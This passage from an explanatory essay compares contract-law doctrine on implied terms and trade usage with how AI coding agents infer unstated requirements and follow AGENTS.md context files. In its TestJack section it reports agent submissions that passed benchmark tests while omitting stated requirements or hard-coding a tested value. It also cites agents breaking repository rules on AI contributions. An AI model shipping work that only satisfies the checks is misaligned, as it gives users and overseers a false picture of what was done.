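Their reply to Choi is less convincing. They calculate from his figures that rewording changed GPT-4.1's verdict in at most 3% of cases in two scenarios and at most 9% in a third, but in roughly 30–50% in the other two. They respond that people disagree too. In another part of Choi's study, the typical person was 21–23 percentage points from the average human answer, and GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points from it. But Choi's objection was that the model changes its answer when the question is rephrased, and distance from the average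 doesn't measure that.

To limit manipulation, they want a party that relies on a model in court to disclose the model, version, prompt and settings, so that the other side can run its own query. Parties could also name the model in the contract before any dispute arises. These safeguards suit litigation, but an AI agent in the middle of a task has no opposing party to check its answer with a different prompt.

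### From hidden clauses to terms nobody agreed

When a researcher removes a clause from a contract, the remaining text may contain clues that a contract with a true gap would lack. In the rapper's contract, readers could still see this sentence in another section: "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." It did not mention gross negligence or the amount, but it was a strong clue to the right answer. The parties probably would not have written it if they had never thought about cancellation.

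Arbel and Hoffman accept that their experiment most closely resembles cases where the parties had an understanding but didn't write it down, or would readily have agreed if they had thought about the point. They guess that most live disputes are of these kinds. If the parties left something out because they disagreed about it, there is no shared intention for any reader to recover.

They are also unsure whether unwritten terms are easier or harder to predict than written ones. People tend to write down what isn't obvious, which would make the hidden clauses harder to predict than real gaps. But models have seen many written clauses in training, which could make the hidden clauses easier, and parties tend to settle predictable disputes, so the gaps that reach a judge may be unusually hard. The 88% therefore can't be carried over to real gaps. Even if it could, a likely term may not be obvious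 enough for the parties to tell the officious bystander "of course".

Still, the experiment weakens the old assumption that a contract reveals almost nothing about what the parties wanted on a point it omits. It supports the paper's proposal that courts treat a prediction as evidence of what the parties wanted.

### Unstated requirements in software

Programming tasks, too, rarely list everything the finished code must do. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., October 2026) audited code that AI agents had submitted to five benchmarks. A benchmark normally counts a task as solved if the code passes a fixed set of tests. The paper's system, TestJack, looks for requirements that those tests missed.

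In TestJack, an auditing agent breaks the prompt into separate requirements and writes a new test for each suspected failure. The test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the submission fails it. A second agent then checks that the prompt requires the behavior being tested, so that TestJack doesn't penalize a submission merely for differing from the reference.

Some requirements are only implied, and the system needs a way to decide whether a reader could have inferred them. It uses the models themselves as the readers. For a requirement q, a model "skips" q if most of its submissions that passed the original tests fail the new test for q. The system then calculates

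ρ(q) = models that skip q / models with at least one passing submission.

If two of six models skip an implied requirement, ρ is 1/3, and TestJack treats the requirement as inferable because most models meet it without being told to.

| Requirement | Share of models that skip it | What TestJack does |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | Any | Rejects submissions that fail |
| Implied | ρ(q) ≤ 1/2 | Rejects submissions that fail |
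| Implied | ρ(q) > 1/2 | Blames the prompt and does not reject submissions on this ground |

TestJack rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of the 4,487 submissions that had passed their benchmarks, because they broke stated or inferable requirements. This lowered the success rate across all attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. The rejection rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software fixes, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose makers had written new tests to avoid weak ones.

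The researchers also found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts had at least one implied requirement that most models skipped. One task asked for a flag showing whether a scrolling text window was following its newest entries, but the prompt didn't say what the flag should show when automatic scrolling was off. The reference solution set it to false, while all 30 audited submissions set it to true. Both readings made sense, and one more sentence in the prompt would have made clear which was intended.

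It can be hard to say what a prompt implies, even with a reference solution. Yao and colleagues built a version of TestJack that audits only a few submissions per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. Only about half of this version's rejections matched the full audit's, and they attribute the mismatches mainly to underspecified prompts.

### Inferring a requirement and acting on it

The half-way threshold is more reliable when most models meet an unstated requirement, since they could evidently infer it. When most skip it, they may still have recognized it. Yao and colleagues point out that training with tests doesn't reward untested behavior, and that the software around an agent often includes instructions to make minimal changes. The models may also share the same misreading. The class labeled ambiguous in TestJack can therefore include requirements that were clear.

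In one of their cases, the prompt asked for a music server to keep track of album artwork and said that the database must have a new column for the image paths. GPT-5.6-sol wrote code that referred to the column but never created it. The submission passed because the benchmark checked only whether the program collected image filenames. Since the prompt stated the requirement, the agent did not need to infer it. It may have overlooked the column or left it out because nothing checked for it.

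In another case, a library website had to count the records it could not move because of conflicts. The benchmark's test had one conflict, and the submitted code always reported one. Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent, and they note that the prompt included the phrase "one failure". They rejected the submission because it also failed to move the records without conflicts.

These results limit what the masking experiment can show about agents. Arbel and Hoffman asked models directly about a missing term, but a working agent has to notice the gap itself and then put effort into filling it. A better experiment would ask the same model what a task requires and then check whether its work complies. In the export task, an agent might answer correctly that the accountants don't need card numbers and still copy every column into the file because no test checks for them.

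### Principals with unusual wishes

Both methods favor the typical answer. TestJack uses the answer that most models give, although its reference solution, which an ordinary user wouldn't have, gives some protection against a popular mistake. In the masking results, accuracy fell from about 94% to 60% when the parties had departed from the default, which suggests how often the typical answer would fail someone with unusual wishes. Any default based on what most parties want has the same weakness.

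Asking more models helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes. All six models answered wrongly on five contracts, and on two of those they chose the same wrong answer. Arbel and Hoffman would therefore look more closely when models disagree, but would not treat agreement as decisive when the terms are unconventional.

They are especially wary of one-off deals between parties from different communities. They cite a dispute between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel over whether a Passover engagement included a second Seder, the ritual meal. Orthodox and Reform practices differ on the second Seder, but the contract's text may give a model no hint of this. For deals like this, they would use a model only if the parties had agreed to it in the contract.

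The owner of the online shop could be in a similar position if her fiscal year ends in June. An agent might read "last year" as January to December, which may be correct for most shops but not for hers, and five other models might well produce the same reading. The dates in her earlier exports would be better evidence of what she means than agreement among the models.

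## Trade usage and past dealings as a source of terms

The dates in the shop owner's earlier exports could form a course of dealing, which is a pattern of conduct between the same two parties in past transactions. A trade usage is a practice so regular in a trade that courts assume the parties expected it, even if they had never dealt with each other before. Either can explain an ambiguous word or add a term that nobody wrote, and courts have sometimes let them change the meaning of words that looked clear.

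### How custom enters a contract

The usual justification is that people don't write down what everyone around them already does. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Van Ness v. Pacard* (1829) concerned a house that a tenant had built on rented land. The court reasoned that local custom may explain whatever a lease leaves out, because everyone is supposed to know the custom and "to contract with a tacit reference to it".

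English courts enforce a custom only if it is notorious (well known to people who do business in that market), certain enough for a judge to state what it requires, reasonable, and consistent with the express terms. The last condition lets parties exclude a custom by writing something different.

The American test is looser than the English one. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), defines a usage of trade as a practice observed so regularly in a place, vocation or trade that a party may justifiably expect it in the transaction at hand. The law professor Lisa Bernstein notes in *Custom in the Courts* (2015) that the Code's official comments reject the strict English standards and presume that a commercially accepted usage is reasonable. A court may hear evidence of usage even when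 the contract looks unambiguous. The party relying on a usage must still prove its existence and scope as facts and give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise.

Section 1-303 also ranks the sources of meaning. Judges must read the sources as consistent whenever that is reasonable, and otherwise the higher-ranked source prevails.

| Source, strongest first | What it consists of | Example for an agent that prepares a shop's files |
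|---|---|---|
| Express terms | What the parties stated | The owner asks for amounts in euros |
| Course of performance | Repeated conduct under the present agreement, which the other party knows about and accepts | Under a standing order for monthly files, the owner has accepted several that leave out canceled orders |
| Course of dealing | Conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties | The files for separate earlier jobs all left out canceled orders |
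| Usage of trade | A practice regular enough in a place or trade to justify expecting it | Shops of this kind regularly leave out canceled orders |

Express terms rank highest, but a course of performance can show that a party waived or modified one. A written rule may therefore stop being binding if both sides keep ignoring it.

Article 9 of the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods binds parties to any usage they have agreed to and any practice they have established between themselves. Unless they agree otherwise, it also binds them to a usage they knew or ought to have known, if parties to that type of contract widely know it and regularly observe it in international trade. The last condition would exclude many purely local customs.

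### A thousand rabbits and 50% protein

In the English case Smith v Wilson, the price of rabbits on a warren was £60 per thousand, and local people counted 100 dozen, or 1,200, as a thousand. The 19,200 rabbits therefore cost £960 by the local count, but would have cost £1,152 if a thousand meant 1,000.

Rossman (1932), a judge of the Oregon Supreme Court, decided a dispute about horse meat scraps in *Hurst v. Lake Co., Inc*. Roscoe Hurst had agreed to sell W.J. Lake & Company 350 tons at $50 a ton with "minimum 50% protein", less $5 a ton for any scraps that tested below 50%. About 140 tons tested between 49.53% and 49.96%, and Lake took the discount on them. Hurst wanted the $700 back because, he said, everyone in the trade treated 49.5% as 50%. Rossman cited the rabbit case and another in which a seller who owed 4,000 shingles could deliver 2,500, because the lumber trade treated two packs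 of a certain size as a thousand.

Lake asked for judgment without a trial, so the court had to assume that Hurst had described the custom correctly. Lake argued that the contract's wording was clear and that the word "minimum" excluded the custom anyway. Rossman rejected both arguments. He reasoned that traders who use a trade term normally intend its trade meaning and can say so if they want the ordinary one. If the words "minimum 50 per cent" were enough to exclude their own trade meaning, the same would be true of every trade term.

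Hurst then had to prove the custom at a trial, and Lake appealed the result in *Hurst v. W.J. Lake*. One of Hurst's witnesses had handled by-products at a packing company for 25 years, and another had seven years in the business. A chemist testified that nobody could measure protein more closely than six-tenths of 1 percent, which would be a sensible reason for the custom. Lake had conceded in a letter that 49.5% counted as 50%, but insisted that "minimum" made a difference. Hurst won, and the court added that it would presume an established dealer knew the customs of its trade.

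### What "chicken" means

In 1957 a Swiss company, Frigaliment, ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from B.N.S., a New York seller. The larger birds turned out to be stewing chickens, which are older and tougher. Frigaliment argued that in the trade "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling and frying.

In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (1960), B.N.S. had only just entered the poultry trade. Judge Friendly therefore held that Frigaliment had to prove either that B.N.S. actually knew the trade usage or that the usage was so widely known that the court could infer that B.N.S. knew it. For that inference, he applied a strict New York test from 1872, which required a usage so well established, notorious and universal that the presumption was "violent" that the parties had contracted with it in mind.

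Frigaliment's witnesses supported its definition but had not relied on it themselves. A buyer for Swiss cooperatives said he would understand "chicken" to mean a broiler, yet in his orders he wrote "broiler" when he wanted a young bird and "fowl" when he wanted an old one. An officer of one of B.N.S.'s suppliers also said the word excluded stewing chickens, but when B.N.S. asked him for chickens, he had asked which kind it wanted. The operator of a processing plant testified for B.N.S. that "Chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey."

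Other evidence favored B.N.S. The contract called for government-inspected Grade A chicken, and the government's grading regulations listed stewing chickens as a class of chicken. Frigaliment was paying 33 cents a pound for the larger birds, but young birds of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, so B.N.S. would have lost money supplying them. Frigaliment's go-between in New York had told B.N.S. that "any kind of chickens" would do.

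Friendly dismissed the claim because Frigaliment had not proved the narrower meaning. He did not decide that "chicken" covers old birds in every contract, and a seller with long experience in the trade might have found the claim harder to defeat.

### A custom that qualified a written price

Nanakuli Paving and Rock, a contractor on Oahu, Hawaii, bought its asphalt from Shell under a 1969 contract that set the price at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery." In January 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Shell raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton. Nanakuli had already committed to jobs that needed 7,200 tons, at prices based on the old figure, and government customers would not let pavers pass on increases. Nanakuli asked Shell for price protection, meaning the old price for those tons, and Shell refused.

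A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. In *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company*, Judge Hoffman (1981) restored it on appeal. Two suppliers of crushed rock, the other main paving material, had testified that they routinely protected pavers from price increases. Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier on the island, had done the same for Nanakuli's larger rival under a contract that didn't mention such protection. Shell had raised its price only twice before under its contract with Nanakuli, and each time it had held the old price for a while, for four months in 1970 and three months in 1971.

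Shell argued that it sold asphalt, so the habits of rock suppliers were irrelevant. Hoffman answered that a company must also follow customs outside its own trade if they are so common where it does business that it should know them. Shell's local representative was in Nanakuli's offices at least weekly, according to Nanakuli, and sometimes helped prepare its bids. Shell also argued that its two earlier concessions were waivers, which would not have obliged it to repeat them, but Hoffman held that the jury could treat the concessions as a course of performance.

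That left the express price term, which ranks above custom. Hoffman held that price protection was an exception to the term and did not totally negate it, because it applied only when prices rose and only to work already committed. This reasoning is a little strained, since a term setting the price at delivery matters most when prices change before then. Shell's own conduct seems a stronger ground for the decision. Bernstein reports that other courts also tend to let a usage modify an express term unless it completely negates the term, which makes the Code's ranking less strict in practice than its text suggests.

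The managers who refused Nanakuli's request had recently taken over asphalt sales and had not seen Nanakuli's contracts before meeting one of its executives in California. They searched the files for written proof of earlier price protection and found none, but did not ask the representative in Hawaii. An AI agent that starts a session with only a contract or an instruction is in a similar position, unless someone has written down the project's conventions or the agent looks for evidence of earlier practice.

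### How uniform trade customs are

Oahu had two asphalt suppliers, and pavers there all faced the same problem with government contracts, so a shared custom was easy to maintain. *The Myth Of Trade Usages* (Bernstein, 2018) argues that many supposed customs are far less uniform. Bernstein studied American trade associations that tried in the early twentieth century to write down their members' customs. Customs that members already agreed on should have been quick to record, but most of the industries took years.

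Hay dealers could not agree on what a "bale" was, or even whether size or weight defined it. One dealer proposed a fifteen-day deadline for requesting certain freight charges, and another proposed nine months. Textile merchants who had worked within three blocks of lower Manhattan for more than thirty years still needed eighteen years to produce 39 pages of rules. Lumber merchants all knew that a "2x4" did not measure two inches by four, but its real size differed between the West and the South, between wet and dry wood, and between the mill and the lumber yard. A government standard settled the matter in 1964.

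These records may exaggerate the disagreement, because associations spend their time on points their members dispute. Bernstein's survey of grain and feed traders around Amarillo, Texas, in the late 1990s is harder to discount. Of those surveyed, 72% said they expected their partners to follow unwritten practices, but none could give an example at first. After further questions 65% did, but half of their examples were already in written industry rules, and most of the rest were maxims such as "My word is my bond."

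She also examined how parties proved usage in 173 sales cases decided between 1970 and 2007. In just over half of the trials that ended with a finding of custom, the only evidence of it came from the parties or their employees. Expert witnesses appeared in at most 31.5% of such trials, and nobody in any of the cases offered statistics on how often traders followed the practice. A party that asserted a usage to avoid losing without a trial succeeded 70% of the time, and in 83% of those successes its only evidence of the usage was a cursory statement by an employee.

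Merchants also do not seem to want judges to look for custom. Bernstein found that arbitrators from the grain and cotton trades did not use unwritten custom to interpret a contract's words. They considered it only when neither the contract nor the trade association's rules covered the issue, and even then they wanted a business reason for it. She favors a more literal reading of contracts between businesses, though she accepts that her findings may not conclusively disprove the assumptions behind the Code.

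Defenders of contextual reading argue that relying on shared practice saves merchants from having to spell everything out. In *More in Defense of U.C.C. Methodology*, Hillman (2002) replied to another critic, Robert Scott, by pointing to the limits in the Code's definitions. Past conduct counts only if it fairly establishes a common understanding, and a practice counts only if it justifies an expectation. On that reading, the disagreement over bales means there was no usage to enforce, and the Code gives the right result.

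That is a good answer to the hay dealers but a weaker one to the court records, which suggest that judges and juries often accept a usage on little more than one side's word. Some evidence also suggests that international arbitrators, who have to compete for business, rely on trade usage, so the grain and cotton tribunals may not be typical. Most participants in the debate accept that neither approach is cheaper in every case. Parties can exclude a particular usage by name, but it is less clear that a general clause excluding all usages would work.

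### Whose custom an AI agent should follow

Drawing on John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence, Rossman distinguished four kinds of meaning a word can have: a popular meaning, a meaning local to a place or trade, a mutual meaning that only the two parties share, and an individual meaning that one party alone gives it. A language model learns many popular and trade meanings from its training data, but it can learn what a word means between this principal and her accountants only from their records or by asking.

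The newcomer rule in the chicken case concerned B.N.S., which might not have known the trade's custom. With an AI agent, the newcomer may instead be the principal, because an agent trained on the writing of many trades may have learned customs she has never heard of. Before giving her words a special trade meaning, the agent should consider whether she belongs to the trade or deals with it often enough to know its terms, since her words can hardly refer to a practice she doesn't know.

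Sometimes an outsider still needs the trade meaning. If a hobbyist asks an agent to design a shelf from 2x4s, the design has to fit the boards the store sells, whether or not she knows their actual size. The agent should use the actual size and tell her what it is, since she may otherwise measure the space for the shelf incorrectly.

Bernstein's findings also give the agent reason to doubt its own sense of what is customary. A model may have learned a supposed custom from people who confidently described their own region's practice as universal, as an employee might when testifying for his employer. Friendly gave less weight to witnesses who did not follow the usage they described, and an agent can similarly check how the people it is working with use the word.

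When two communities have different conventions, the agent can often avoid choosing between them. The date 03/04 means March 4 to most Americans and April 3 to most Britons, but both will understand it if the agent writes out the month. If the choice would change the substance of the work, such as which orders go into a file, the ranking in section 1-303 is a sensible guide to whose practice should prevail.

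In the export task, "last year" is an express term, so a custom may explain it but not replace it. If the earlier exports all run from July to June and the owner accepted them, the agent should use those dates, even if most shops mean January to December. A single earlier export would be weaker evidence because it doesn't establish a pattern. If the earlier exports conflict, the agent should ask her which dates she wants.

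## Repository instruction files and project memory

Once the shop owner has explained her fiscal year to an agent, she won't want to explain it again next month. But a coding agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, so somebody has to record the answer, usually in a context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. This file holds the project's standing rules, and the agent's software loads it automatically. Some agents also write notes for their own later use.

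### What developers put in the files

The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the AGENTS.md format, requires no particular fields or headings. Kearns (2026) suggests in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that a file can cover where the relevant code is, which commands to run, which files need special handling and what must be true before a change counts as complete.

For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 public repositories to find out what developers write in them. The files vary a lot; one has 21 lines, while another has 329 lines in 74 sections. Instructions about testing appear in 75.9% of the files, 70.8% cover implementation details and 68.1% describe the architecture, but only 14.8% mention security and 14.5% mention performance.

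### How agents load the files and settle conflicts

A large project can have many context files, and the Agentic AI Foundation mentions a repository with 88. A file in the top folder applies to the whole project, and a file in a subfolder applies to the code there. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code combine these files in slightly different ways, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and Anthropic's Claude Code documentation.

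| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded at the start | The user's personal file, then at most one file per folder, from the project's top folder down to the folder where the agent starts | The organization's, user's and project's files, down to the folder where the agent starts |
| Files in lower folders | Not loaded | Loaded when the agent opens something in that folder |
| Order | General rules first, specific rules last | The same |
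| Size | Stops adding files at 32 KiB in total, unless the user raises the limit | Recommends under 200 lines per file |
| Contradictions | Later text is supposed to prevail | The model may follow either rule |

Both agents join the files into one text, so the model receives the general rule along with the specific rule meant to replace it, and has to work out which to follow. In Codex, a developer can avoid this within a single folder by adding a file called AGENTS.override.md, which makes Codex ignore the ordinary AGENTS.md beside it.

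Under the Agentic AI Foundation's rule for conflicts, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence, and the user's explicit prompt overrides every file. Anthropic is more cautious and warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily."

The loading rules can also leave out a file that someone relies on. Because Codex adds files from the top folder down, a very long general file can use up the size limit before Codex reaches the specific one. Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. A developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md for personal notes can therefore stop the agent from reading the team's AGENTS.md without realizing it.

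### Standing terms for every job

Companies that trade regularly often sign a framework agreement whose terms apply to every later order, so each order can be short. A context file does much the same for prompts. Its rules are express terms that the principal states once, so they should rank above trade usage and past dealings.

A rule in the instruction file still applies when the prompt doesn't address it. If the file forbids new third-party packages and the user asks for a chart, the agent should use the project's existing packages. If the user tells the agent to install a charting package, it should follow the prompt instead of the file.

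The comparison fails in several ways, most obviously because nothing makes the agent comply, whereas a supplier that breaks a framework agreement may have to pay damages. Anthropic describes context files as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook for anything that must happen every time. A hook is a command the software runs at a fixed point, such as before each commit (a saved set of changes), whatever the model decides. Other developers seem to be moving in this direction. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eight coding agents in April and July 2026 and found that rules of behavior were moving out of written prompts and into configuration.

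The person prompting the agent may also never have seen some of the repository's rules, because anyone who can edit the repository can add one. Claude Code can load further rules partway through a job, when it first opens a subfolder, whereas the parties to a contract normally settle its terms before the work starts.

Instruction files also need more specific wording than contracts. Lawyers can write "reasonable" into a contract because a judge can decide later what it requires, but an agent has no judge to consult during a task. Anthropic therefore recommends wording that someone can verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly".

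### Whether the files help agents finish tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of model and agent software on two sets of Python tasks. The first set had 300 SWE-bench tasks from popular repositories without context files. The second, built for the study, had 138 tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written context files. The agents tried every task without a context file and with a model-generated one. They also tried the second set with the developers' own files.

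None of the files made a statistically significant difference compared with having no file. Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. Model-written files raised costs by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files raised them by at most 19% on average.

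The agents spent the extra money on extra work. With a context file, they ran more tests and searched and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 14–22% more reasoning tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Many context files include an overview of the repository, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that these overviews didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the context files and reread them, even though their text was already in its prompt.

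These results provide little evidence about house rules, because the tests checked only whether the code worked. An agent that followed the project's naming conventions would score no better than one that ignored them. Python may also be an easy case, since models already know its common tools well. The researchers still think context files are useful for unusual practices and advise developers to leave out anything the repository already explains.

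Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with newer models. Codex attempted 17 tasks from three Python repositories, and Claude Code attempted 15 of them. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: no context file, the full file in the prompt, or topic pages it could open when needed. This gave 288 usable runs.

| Condition | Claude Code tasks passed | Codex tasks passed |
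|---|---|---|
| No context | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

A small study can miss a real difference, so Khatri added equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a given bound. Two conditions count as equivalent if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in their pass rates lies within that bound in either direction. By this standard, the data ruled out differences of 10 percentage points or more for Claude Code and 15 or more for Codex.

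Those bounds offer limited reassurance. In Khatri's simulation, a study of this size detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 120–200 tasks. Most of the tasks either always passed or always failed, so there were few on which a context file could have made a difference. Khatri therefore treats the bounds as describing only these runs.

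The failures may be more informative. Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than information. In one, the agent built all of a subtle optimization but introduced a bug that no list of conventions would have prevented. In another, the task required code that refreshed login tokens in advance, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. This case is less clear-cut because a rule about refreshing tokens might have helped. Khatri leaves open whether files written for a particular task would do better.

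### Why one study found savings and another found higher costs

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about cost. Codex redid 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, median running time fell by 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 16.6%.

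Running time and cost are different quantities, which explains part of the disagreement. The median total number of tokens, including those the model read, rose by 1.3% in the same experiment. A model generates its output one token after another but can read its input much faster, so writing less can shorten a run even if the agent reads slightly more. Lulla and colleagues measured tokens and time but did not calculate a price. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) blurs this distinction by citing an earlier experiment as showing a cut of about 20% in generation costs, a figure that matches the fall in Lulla and colleagues' average output tokens.

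That can't be the full explanation, because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, and a run that produces fewer of them should normally be cheaper. The two studies match most closely on Codex with GPT-5.2 and developer-written files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that its average cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54, but the margins were $0.11 and $0.23, so the true change could be much smaller. Lulla and colleagues also limited their sample to small changes and to files that covered conventions, architecture and a project description.

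The instructions in a context file probably matter more than whether a repository has one. One repository in Khatri's experiment had a context file warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and its average running time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This was an exploratory result from five tasks, and Codex showed no similar saving. Still, a warning about slow tests could plausibly save time, and an instruction to test everything could increase costs.

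Lulla and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which the file spares the agent from exploring the repository. The step counts in the larger study are evidence against this. Khatri proposes that the two studies disagree because tasks that are borderline for one agent may be trivial or impossible for another. That may be part of the reason, but Khatri wrongly describes the larger study as one of Claude-family agents. Three of its four combinations used other models.

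### Whether agents follow the rules

A rule can be useful even if it doesn't raise the success rate, provided agents follow it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow such rules in real projects. It compares 621 versions of context files from 268 repositories with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force.

A language model first extracted 14,902 possible instructions. The researchers kept the 6,552 that were explicit, described a concrete action and would leave evidence in the project's files. Another model wrote small programs to check them, and 4,123 instructions got a program that passed the researchers' acceptance tests. Of those, 2,053 had at least one relevant commit. For each of them the researchers calculated

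compliance rate = relevant commits that satisfy the instruction / all relevant commits.

Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some. The average rate was 59.8%, but few instructions had a rate close to that.

Small samples explain some of this split. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and about a quarter of instructions had only one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

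The checking programs are a bigger worry. When one of the researchers inspected 94 of them, only 67 did what the instruction required. The most common error was to treat an example in the context file as a literal requirement. A program with that error will probably reject every commit, so agents appear never to follow the instruction, and checking more commits won't correct the mistake. Many of the programs also erred in the opposite direction, reporting compliance when they had nothing to check. Voria and colleagues filtered out commits without relevant file types, but they can't say how the remaining errors balance out. The sharp split is therefore probably real but exaggerated.

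The study also had no comparison with agents that lacked the instruction, so some apparent obedience may be what the agents would have done anyway. Agents followed rules about code details more often than rules about testing, with averages of 63.6% and 49.2%, and the difference remained when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Copilot's average of 66.0% was higher than Claude Code's 52.2%, though their context files contained different instructions.

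Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that agents follow context files well, but they measured compliance with an easier kind of instruction. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Naming a tool helps an agent do something it already needs to do, whereas a rule about testing or style may add work that the task doesn't require.

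Some rules determine whether an agent may contribute at all. Voria and colleagues describe RepoComplianceBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues that tests four agents on 106 issues in repositories with policies on AI contributions. The policies include outright bans, duties to disclose AI use and checks to complete before submitting. Voria and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that agents sometimes break documented rules. A ban is an especially demanding test because an agent can obey it only by declining the work its user requested.

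### What is gained and lost by writing a rule down

In the Hawaiian asphalt dispute, Shell's new managers searched the files for the old practice of price protection and found nothing. A context file is meant to prevent that problem by putting the rule in writing, where colleagues can read it, object to it and see from the repository's history who added it and when. Anthropic suggests adding a rule when the agent makes the same mistake twice, or when a user types the same correction she typed last session.

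A written rule is also easier to check, but only 13.8% of the statements that Voria and colleagues started with led to a check. "Run the linter" (a program that looks for errors and bad style) is a clear instruction, but the finished files don't show whether the agent did it. For rules like that, a log of the agent's commands or a hook is better evidence than the code.

Written rules go out of date more easily than customs, which change as people's behavior changes. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers mostly maintain context files through small additions and seldom delete anything. Anthropic now offers an audit command that checks for contradictions, references to missing files and instructions written for older models. It can't easily distinguish an obsolete rule from a valid one that everybody is breaking. Contract law has the same difficulty with express terms that both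 sides have stopped observing. An agent that notices recent code contradicting the file should tell the user about the conflict before relying on either.

Each added rule also leaves the model less attention for the others. Anthropic advises keeping files under 200 lines because it believes longer files reduce compliance. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length on task success, which is compatible with Anthropic's view because task success and compliance are different measures.

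The last risk is that a list makes whatever it omits look unimportant. The legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* holds that mentioning one thing excludes others. This makes some sense for a contract that specialists negotiated line by line, but much less for a file that developers add to whenever an agent does something they dislike. Roughly 85% of context files don't mention security, and it would clearly be wrong to infer that the developers who wrote them accept insecure code.

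None of these experiments tested whether agents neglect matters that a context file omits. Until someone tests this, developers can add a line saying that a list is not exhaustive, as contract drafters often do, although agents follow vague lines like this least reliably.

### Notes the agent writes for itself

Claude Code has a second store, which Anthropic calls auto memory. It is on by default for sessions on the user's own computer, and the agent decides what to save. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections, approaches the user has approved, current work and deadlines, and where to find outside information. The agent is supposed to leave out anything it could learn from the code or that CLAUDE.md already covers.

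At the start of each session the software loads an index of these notes, up to the first 200 lines or 25 KB, and the agent opens the detailed notes when it needs them. All the notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent working on the same project may have different ones. Users can read, edit and delete the notes, but they are not required to check them.

A context file that the principal wrote or approved contains her own words, while a memory note contains the agent's interpretation of them and is more like one party's private diary of past dealings. A course of dealing requires a common understanding, which a note that only one side has read can't show by itself. The agent should treat such a note as a reminder of where to look for evidence, and give more weight to one the user has confirmed.

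Errors in these notes can also build up, because the agent may later summarize its own summaries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping an unaltered record of events and deriving the memory from it, with each item linked to its source. If the agent rewrites its notes in place, whatever it drops is lost, and nobody can check the shorter version against the original. Claude Code timestamps many of its notes, which helps a reader spot old ones but doesn't show what the user originally said.

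In the export task, suppose the owner once let the agent delete a folder of trial exports. If the agent saves this as "the owner wants old exports deleted", an agent reading the note next year may treat it as standing permission and delete exports that have no other copy. The note should record which folder the owner meant and when she gave permission, and the agent should ask again before deleting a different one.

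## The duty of reasonable care and skill

The shop owner can tell the agent when her fiscal year ends, but she is unlikely to think of adding that it should work competently. People who hire accountants don't write that either, because the law supplies the term. Section 13 of the UK's *Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982* adds to service contracts a term that a supplier acting in the course of a business "will carry out the service with reasonable care and skill." Because this term is implied in law, nobody has to show that it was necessary or obvious in the particular contract.

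Solicitors Journal's *Provisions on services contracts in the CRA 2015* explains that section 13 now covers contracts between businesses. Section 49 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* covers services to consumers, and the Act's official notes describe the standard as the same in both sections. Businesses can expressly exclude section 13, which is a default rule, but a trader cannot exclude the duty it owes a consumer.

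### Careful work can still fail

According to the same notes, the duty concerns how a trader carries out a service rather than the result. A trader who works carelessly breaches it even if the job turns out well, and it follows that one who works carefully has met it even if the job fails. A promise about the result has to come from another term, such as one requiring fitness for purpose.

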